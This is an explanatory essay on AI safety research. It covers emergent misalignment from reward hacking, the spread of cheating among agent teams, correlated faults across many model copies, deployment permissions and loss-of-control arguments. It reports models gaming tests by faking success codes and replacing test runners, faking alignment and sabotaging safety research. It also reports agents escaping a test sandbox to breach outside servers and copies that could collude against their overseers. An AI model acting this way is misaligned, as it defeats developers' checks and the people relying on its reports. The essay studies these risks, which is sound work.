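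*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers. The researchers told a model about certain cheats, either in its prompt or by training it on documents that described them. One cheat made a program exit with a success code before any tests had run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats worked. After the model had learned to cheat, it pretended in unrelated tests to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research, although the training had rewarded none of this.

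When narrow training produces broad misbehaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so training that reinforces cheating also reinforces the bad character.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, but the cheating no longer conflicts with its instructions, and the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear. This supports the explanation based on character, because the rewarded actions are the same and only their apparent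 meaning has changed.

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the result. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. All of them learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst runs, the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was between 4.0% and 6.4%. Training on documents about the cheats raised this to as much as 12.8%. Much of the increase came from one test, in which a model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. One small model did so 65% of the time, but misbehaved no more than 5.5% of the time on any of the other reported tests. A comparison model trained without the cheats also became slightly more likely to misbehave.

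Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling the models about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet its scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero. The researchers then told the models that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned AI, hoping that disobedience would produce broader misalignment. The models soon went back to cheating but otherwise behaved as before. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks, not a general drive to gain reward. The models are not immune to broad misalignment, since both develop it when researchers train them directly on examples of insecure code.

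*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) had clearer success. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. On a combined measure of misalignment, five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above the scores of runs that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting brought the scores back to about the level of those honest runs. The models had learned about the cheats from their prompts, so the wider misbehaviour can appear without training on documents.

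Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents, which said that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses and is therefore compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, defending the claim in debate and judging its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than before, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

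It is well established that models learn to cheat when training rewards it. Wider misalignment also occurs in some models and training set-ups, but it doesn't reliably follow from cheating, and nobody knows exactly which conditions produce it. Developers already have some ways to prevent it, but even the most promising, inoculation prompting, doesn't work everywhere. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it.

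### Traits passed through training data

A developer can also pass a fault on by training a new model on an old model's work. If an agent's records include a thousand repairs that merely fooled the tests, and nobody spots them, the next model will learn to imitate them as if they were good repairs. Descriptions of bad behaviour could also pass a fault on. Golechha and colleagues think that documents about reward hacking could easily slip into a model's early training data, and may already have done so. Wide use of AI produces more of these bad repairs and more documents describing bad behaviour.

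Filtering would solve much of this problem if the filter could recognise the bad material, but in subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the material looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and punctuation, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

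If the same thing happened with a tendency to deceive, a developer could inspect every training example and find nothing wrong. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in the open models they studied. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the background instructions used in training, but only about 13% of the time without them.

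Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in larger OpenAI models, but they used a training service whose methods are not public, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too. Even so, a dangerous aim is unlikely to survive several generations through a preference that disappears when the prompt changes, and ordinary imitation of undetected cheating looks like the bigger risk.

### Does the market breed selfish AI?

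Developers copy successful designs, including their competitors', so selection can also act on the market as a whole. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this selection will probably favour selfish AI. Here "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system's traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

Natural selection requires individuals to differ, later individuals to resemble earlier ones, and some variants to spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions because companies will use different systems, base new systems on old ones, and copy whatever works best. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second company's AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. If it does and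 isn't caught, other companies have a reason to imitate it.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes selection of any kind:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ measures a trait, such as willingness to break rules, and $w$ is the number of successors a system has. Bars denote averages, and $\Delta z$ is the change in the trait from a system to its successors. The equation alone does not determine whether rule-breaking will spread or decline. It tends to spread if rule-breaking systems have more successors than average, which makes the covariance positive, and to decline if buyers reject such systems, which makes the covariance negative.

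In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people decide which AI systems to develop, sell and replace. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. That process meets Hendrycks's three conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making copies of itself. Engineers also share ideas between designs and make large deliberate changes, which further weakens the comparison with evolution.

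The objection refutes any general claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it doesn't show that people will breed safe AI, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and armies may want aggressive AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would become very dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision.

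Breeders also have a limitation that Darwin described in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Similarly, a clever AI might know what its developers were looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but not to Christiano. In the invented example, people remove tampering whenever they see it, and the foresighted share still rises from 5% to 39%. This requires only that foresighted policies turn up occasionally at the start. The honest share rises just as much, though, so selection by people who see only part of a system's behaviour doesn't have to end badly.

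The argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power doesn't depend on evolution. In a 2026 Quillette article, Boudry says this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### Who bears the cost of misaligned AI

Edelman's main objection was that Christiano's account requires companies to ignore a problem that hurts them. Carbon dioxide mostly harms people other than the emitter, which makes climate change hard to solve. A misaligned AI is more like a dishonest accountant, because the company that employs it suffers much of the damage. An AI would also have to hide its tampering almost perfectly, since a few discoveries would alarm its users.

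Like Carlsmith's example of Boeing, this argument is convincing for faults that people can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, without waiting for a regulator. But another participant in the discussion replied that a company can make bad behaviour disappear without finding out why it happened. If the company punishes accounting fraud during training, the AI may become honest or learn to hide fraud better. Either way, the reports of fraud stop, so the company has little reason to investigate further. Regulators might even require everyone to use the same fix. The participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

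Suppose, again with invented figures, that tampering costs a company $2 million a year. Retraining its AI on the known cases would cost $100,000 and remove 95% of the loss. A new training process that gives the AI no reason to tamper would cost $5 million and remove all of it. The second fix costs $4.9 million more and saves only another $100,000 a year, so the extra spending would take 49 years to pay for itself. The company will choose the cheaper fix even if it bears the entire cost of the tampering it knows about. In doing so, it ignores the chance that retraining has only made some of the tampering harder to see.

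Some evidence suggests that fixes can hide faults. Williams and colleagues' filter replaced lies about bookings with subtler manipulation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it in place, so that it appears only in particular contexts. Golechha and colleagues found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs led some models to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. None of these experiments involved a model planning months ahead, so they are better evidence that a simple fix can hide a fault than that it creates long-term aims.

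Christiano thought companies would probably adopt a proper solution if it were fairly easy. If it were difficult, he expected competition to push them towards retraining on whatever tampering they caught, with each company reasoning that others would do the same. He also thought researchers could probably find out by experiment whether a system had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid detection.

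To tell whether retraining has fixed a fault or only hidden it, a developer could keep some checks out of training. For example, it could interview a sample of customers six months after each job and use their answers only to measure the AI. If the usual checks showed less tampering after retraining but the interviews showed as much as before, the developer would know that retraining had hidden the fault.

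## How many running copies make rare faults common and shared

Even a test that a developer keeps out of training will miss a fault that is rare enough. Suppose a refund agent wrongly deletes a customer's records once in every 100 million tasks. A developer that tests it on 5,000 tasks has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing this. If the agent does 10 million tasks a day after release, it will very probably delete somebody's records within a month.

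If the chance of a fault on one task is $p$, the chance of finishing that task without one is $1-p$. If the tasks are independent, meaning that a fault on one makes a fault on another no more or less likely, the chance of finishing $N$ tasks without a fault is $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one fault is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

which is close to $1-e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small. Thirty days of refunds make 300 million tasks, so $Np$ is 3 and the chance is about 95%. After a single day it is about 10%.

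A test that finds no faults is weak evidence for the same reason. After $n$ clean tasks, a developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about $3/n$. With 5,000 tasks, that limit is one in 1,667, which would still allow 6,000 faults a day.

Developers can run much larger tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model and had its successor write the next reply. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts of how often each would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though the worst was 21 times too low. Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations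 and a similar share of simulated ones. Even so, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting faults that no test has shown

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers can't detect this from one refusal, but they can measure the probability of an answer, which varies between requests. Jones and colleagues wrote requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they used the model's output probabilities to calculate how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies.

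They then took only the ten requests with the highest probabilities and converted each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises, so they fitted a line to the ten points and extended it.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer with probability $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from $-4$ to $-3$. The method shrinks it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase in requests, giving $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.56%, for the worst of 10,000 and about 5.4% for the worst of a million. The earlier formula, with a different $p$ for each request, then gives the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment.

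When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, they did so 72% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance that a deployment would produce any harmful answer were less accurate, off by a factor of about 20 on average even with 1,000 requests. They also forecast which standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability.

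This is accurate enough to warn a developer about a fault that testing hasn't shown, but hardly enough to rule one out. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and assumed that users would keep making the same kinds of request. The method also works only if the danger rises gradually from ordinary requests to the worst ones. A model that misbehaved only when it learned its monitors were off might show no sign of this on ordinary requests, and the ten highest scores would then be unrelated to that fault.

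In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study rare answers to a single request. When they took only the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they altered a model so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one.

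It is harder to find out what the rare misbehaviour would look like. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour on 21 simple tasks. The accurate methods needed too much compute, and those that needed less gave unrepresentative examples.

### One trigger, many copies

Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too. A mild example is "calculator hacking", which began with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found this in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, among users who had only the model in common.

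Correlation can make faults happen together without changing their average number. For example, two fleets of a million agents could each average one fault a day. In the first, each agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, so ten or more faults on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years. The second fleet normally has no faults, but on one day in 10,000, something that all the agents read makes 1% of them fail, which is 10,000 faults at once. Over ten years, the first fleet has about 3,650 scattered faults, while the second has a 70% chance of no faults and a 30% chance of at least one day with 10,000.

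People can usually cope with scattered faults. A bank can reverse a wrong payment, and a hospital whose system fails can send patients to another hospital. When many systems fail together, the backups may fail too, and there may not be enough people to step in. Likewise, if copies of a misaligned model turned against people one at a time, the first would be easy to overpower and would put everyone on guard against the others. Copies that acted together could help one another. In Christiano's scenario, a war or some other disaster triggers a correlated fault in which AI systems turn on people.

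A shared trigger might not affect every copy, because the copies have different instructions, stored notes and users. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Shared weights make repair easier, since a developer can correct or withdraw every copy it controls at once, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. But OpenAI's response took several days, and a coordinated attack might take less time.

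Buying from several suppliers may not do much to prevent shared faults, because different products could have the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models, because the best models are so expensive to build. Those models also learn from overlapping data, and increasingly from one another's output.

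### Faults that arise between agents

Agents can also cause trouble when each works properly on its own. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may end up in a conflict that leaves them worse off than a deal would. And agents that are supposed to compete may collude, for example by keeping prices high.

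In one of their experiments, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned to pull over to the right, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In another experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about them, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer less than 60%. No single rewrite had to introduce many errors for this to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) connects AI with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures combine unexpectedly in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another.

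A fault can also spread because agents copy it. The most detailed evidence is Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. In most experiments, they could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected.

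Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then read the record cheated. These agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, but it also contained code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could do.

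Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because the planted cheaters were the only cheating neighbours assigned at random.

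The cheating spread through text that agents read, without any change to their weights, and faded quickly when the text was gone. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

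The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the high rates apply more to that model than to AI agents in general. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%, but in teams they mostly failed once the record showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Still, the study shows that a developer can test a model alone, find that it rarely cheats, and be badly wrong about how a team of the same model will behave.

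Attackers can design a message to spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which one doctored image passed harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. If each affected agent passes such an image to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds.

Large numbers of AI agents already interact in public. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, opened in January 2026, and people can post there only through their agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at more than two million. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced those norms on others. Such behaviour could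 spread bad habits as easily as good ones. But *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the site's social life largely an illusion, with much more social output than substance, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes continuing doubts about how many participants are agents acting without people. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents can organise themselves to do anything difficult.

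### Could many linked systems amount to a superintelligence?

Some researchers at Google DeepMind think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, one agent organises the writing of a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses them. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could. With enough specialists and a good way of finding them, such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone having set out to build AGI.

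*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to superintelligence, which it defines roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. A company's chief executive can't talk to every employee, so companies need layers of managers. An AI in charge of a million agents might communicate with all of them directly. The agents could also be copies with the same objective, which would remove many of the quarrels that slow human organisations.

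Running many copies helps with some problems, because the formula for rare faults also applies to rare successes. If one attempt at a proof has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 50,000 have more than 99%. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”*, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, after about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer could check the proof, so the agents didn't need a person to tell them which of their ideas had worked.

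The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model may all get stuck in the same place. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much identical models gain from working together, beyond the speed of working in parallel. Many problems also lack a quick way to recognise a good answer. If a million agents produced a million plans for running a country, it would still be hard to choose the best one. Tomašev and colleagues say the cost of connecting agents also matters, since a network with few connections can't combine many skills.

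A network could therefore be superintelligent in some fields well before it was in nearly all of them. It also might not be misaligned or have a single aim. A stock market combines more information than any trader has, but it doesn't try to keep itself open, and the same could be true of Drexler's collections of AI services.

A collective aim could still emerge. Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only promotes engaging posts or filters out unwanted ones, but together they steadily push users' political views in one direction. They call this area speculative, and know of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent with its own goals. More immediately, someone could deliberately give thousands of capable agents a common objective, as OpenAI did with its mathematical problem. If the objective were flawed, or the agents shared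 an unwanted aim from training, the group would already be organised to pursue it.

### From a fault to a catastrophe

Even when at least one fault is very likely, the chance of a catastrophe depends on how often faults lead to one. The refund agent deletes somebody's records about 36 times a year, and most of those customers will complain. If one fault in a million led to a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.004%. If one in 1,000 did, it would be about 3.6%. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it surely differs between an agent that handles refunds and one that can break into computers. Some faults are already serious. Xun and colleagues recount that in 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

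Most faults also end when the task does. An agent that deletes the wrong record doesn't go on to hide the deletion and look for more records to delete. Even millions of unrelated mistakes wouldn't add up to an attempt to gain power, because they don't serve a common goal. A rare fault becomes relevant to misaligned superintelligence when the fault is that a system adopts an unwanted goal and is capable enough to keep pursuing it. With enough copies running, a single copy in an unusual situation might start pursuing such a goal, and others might join in if they had the same disposition.

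The best protection against that may be to have different systems check one another. Suppose a checker misses one dangerous action in 1,000. Adding a second checker that fails independently would reduce the misses to one in a million. If one in ten of the first checker's misses comes from a weakness they share, the pair misses about one in 10,000, 100 times as many as if they failed independently. If both have the same weaknesses, the second checker adds nothing. Tomašev and colleagues likewise propose several layers of defence, and say these will be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

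Vaid's results are fairly encouraging. The reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, so a model can recognise a fault that it would commit itself. A team that included Claude Opus 5.5 would also have had a member that reported the faulty test. But these cheats were not hidden, and the reviewer had no reason to let them through. If the reviewer and the agent were copies of a misaligned model, the reviewer might have such a reason and could collude with the agent.

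Systems with different habits can get in each other's way, as the two driving models showed, but Hammond and colleagues still recommend diversifying models. They also recommend monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. A developer that gives a new version to 1% of its agents for a week will catch a fault that appears in ordinary work before it reaches the other 99%, but will miss one whose trigger comes a year later, when every agent has the update.

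## How wider access raises the harm a misaligned system can do

The harm a fault does depends on what the model can access. In a customer-service chat, a model that sometimes reports a failed step as a success may tell a shopper that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The shopper complains a week later and the shop pays the refund. If the same model helps run a power grid, it may tell the control room that a line is back in service when it is still down. The operators then rely on a line that carries no power. The power flows through other lines instead, which may overload and shut off within minutes.

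The same model, with the same fault, can do more harm on a power grid than in a less critical job because far more depends on the grid, its parts depend closely on one another, and people have little time to react. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, call a use of AI "high-stakes" if a malfunction would probably do severe damage and could spread before anyone stopped it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Malfunctions aren't necessarily more likely in these areas, but they do more damage.

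Stix and colleagues also estimate the economic damage from a scenario in which AI systems managing energy cause longer and longer blackouts and finally lock people out of the controls. They assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months, or 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. At a loss of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage comes to between $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. They call this "bounded" loss of control, because people could eventually contain it, and reserve "strict" for permanent outcomes such as extinction. Of the 12 scenarios they found concrete enough to price, eight were bounded and four strict. They don't estimate how likely any of them is.

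### Context, affordances and permissions

Researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies would let an AI escape human control, and how strong they would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things outside the model that people can already change.

The deployment context is the task together with its setting. In an army, an AI that transcribes old documents is far less dangerous than one that helps choose targets. Affordances are the resources and channels through which a system could affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what the system is allowed to do with them. To post on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both access to the site and permission to post there.

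In one worked example, a user wants an AI agent to manage an email inbox. The first plan gives the agent access to the internet and the user's calendar and files, along with permission to send and delete messages. The agent doesn't need the internet to answer emails, and it can archive messages instead of deleting them. It could attach any private file to an outgoing email, so the user either limits it to one folder or approves each message before it is sent. It only needs to see which hours are free on the calendar. With these limits, the agent can still do nearly all of the job, but a fault would do much less damage.

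Bengio and colleagues use almost the same scheme, but call the importance of the surrounding systems "criticality" and affordances "access". Stix helped to write their report too, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The main difference is that Apollo's first category also covers the task, which matters when an AI does something harmless inside an important organisation.

Here is how both schemes apply to one model in three jobs.

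| | Chat assistant | Company software agent | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Answers a shop's customers | Maintains a firm's payment software | Helps a developer to train its next model |
| Criticality | Low | Moderate, or high at a large bank | High |
| Affordances, or access | The conversation | Code, test servers, the internet | Large computing clusters, training data, perhaps model weights |
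| Permissions | Reply | Change code, and release it after approval | Run experiments and edit training code |
| What a misaligned model could do | Mislead customers, one conversation at a time | Steal data or hide a flaw in the payment system | Tamper with its successor or copy weights |

The research agent is in the best position to do lasting harm, even though it has no contact with customers. If a government banned outside sales of the model, the other two jobs would end but the research agent's would continue.

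An agent's permissions can be stated in its prompt or enforced by software. If a $500 payment limit appears only in the prompt, a misaligned agent can simply ignore it. If the payment system rejects anything larger, the agent has to break the system or trick somebody who can override it. Both frameworks are most useful when software enforces the permissions, and even then they depend on how well it does so.

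### Why customers widen permissions

Security specialists have long advised firms to give every program the fewest permissions it needs. Competition can make this advice expensive to follow. Suppose two travel agencies use the same AI. One has an employee approve every hotel booking, while the other lets the AI book anything under $2,000, so it can confirm trips in seconds, even overnight. When the first agency starts losing customers, it drops the approvals as well. A year later both let the AI issue refunds, and after that they let it negotiate with hotels. Each change looks reasonable because the previous one went well, and neither agency has much reason to take a permission back.

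A firm may also gain from a permission that does more harm than good overall. Suppose a permission saves an agency $300,000 a year but exposes it to $100,000 of expected losses, and exposes hotels, guests and banks to another $400,000. The agency gains $200,000, even though the permission causes a net loss of $200,000 across everyone affected. If the agency had to pay for all the damage, it would have reason to refuse the permission. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law can reliably make it pay, since AI harms are hard to trace and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user.

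The same pressure applies to other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect some deployers to cut back on those that are costly or slow to develop, especially if they believe early adopters will gain a lasting advantage. Armies and governments may reason this way about their rivals, as AI developers do about theirs.

This argument rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how quickly firms widen permissions. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps, which fits the argument, but those users also interrupt the agent more often. The finding also may not apply to places like power stations, where mistakes can be more dangerous. Firms have reasons to be careful, because they suffer from many of their own AI's mistakes and because their insurers and regulators may object. Permissions will probably widen fastest where mistakes do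 little harm to the firm using the AI.

Stix and colleagues warn that a very capable system might itself persuade poorly informed users to grant it more access, and they suggest that deployers consider whether an agent should be able to ask for it.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues think that these pressures will eventually produce what they call a "state of vulnerability". An advanced AI system would then have enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something triggered it, or would be able to get that access by itself. They compare this to sitting on a powder keg. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

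1. The AI capabilities that matter for loss of control keep improving.
2. The benefits of using AI in high-stakes settings, with broad access, keep growing.
3. Restrictions on at least some systems therefore give way, or a system gets around them.
4. Nobody can guarantee that such a system will never act on a misaligned aim or malfunction.
5. Loss of control therefore follows at some point, unless safeguards hold it off indefinitely.

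The first two premises fit what has happened so far. The third is less certain, because some restrictions last for decades despite commercial pressure. Large passenger jets still fly with two pilots, for example, although airlines would save money with one. But restrictions have to hold everywhere, because a single failure is enough to create the danger. If each of 50 countries had an independent 2% chance of giving some system too much access in a given decade, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

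The definition also includes systems that could get the access by themselves, which makes the state of vulnerability easier to reach. A superintelligence that could break into any bank would put the world in this state even if no customer had given it permission. So the permissions customers grant matter most while AI is capable enough to misuse access but not yet able to get it without permission.

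The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is the weakest. Something that nobody can rule out may still never happen. If the chance of a trigger is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens stays below 2%. The conclusion therefore holds only if the danger doesn't shrink quickly as people learn to manage it. Stix and colleagues reply that every new model, task or permission is another "roll of the dice", and that it is prudent to assume the worst when nobody can prove a system safe. That is a reasonable rule for planning, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the argument, points out that no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults, but this is also true of airliners, nearly all of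 which land safely.

The trigger also matters, because a catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence requires a system that pursues an unwanted aim. Stix and colleagues also include "pure malfunctions", in which a system breaks. Their example is an early language model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a certain rare string of letters. A fault like that in a grid controller could black out a region, but the controller wouldn't resist engineers' attempts to fix it.

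### Enough human-level AIs

Wider access might make AI dangerous even if it is no smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that human-level AIs could overpower humanity through their numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI already has the chips to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated that the developer could run several hundred million of them for about a year each.

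The calculation is a simple division. If training takes $C$ operations and one copy needs $r$ operations a second, the same computing power can run

$$N=\frac{C}{r\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With $C=10^{30}$ and $r=10^{14}$, $N$ is about 320 million. But Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below $10^{26}$ operations, and with that figure and the same $r$, $N$ is only about 32,000. Developers own many more chips than one training run uses, so the real population could be much larger. Still, cheaper training weakens this part of the argument unless running a copy becomes cheaper as well.

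The copies would also have to work together, which would require a common aim, a way to communicate without alarming people, and enough loyalty that none gave the others away. Karnofsky asked whether they could defeat humanity if they tried, and left the question of why they would try to other essays. He thought different companies' AIs might side with each other against people rather than keep one another in check.

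Software can't physically occupy a building, so copies of a misaligned system would also need money, human helpers or machines, and computers that people couldn't switch off. Deployment matters most to the argument here, because copies that already handled payments, wrote software for armies and ran factories would start with much of this. Copies confined to one developer's data centre would have to get all of it from inside, and the developer's staff could cut the power.

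### Agents that left their tests

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence about both coordination and access. The company was testing how well several models could break into software, using a setup meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out anyway, compromising part of OpenAI's research systems and then breaking into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model for internal use only. An earlier OpenAI statement (2026) says the agents also got into four accounts at other services.

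The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring program would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were found, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

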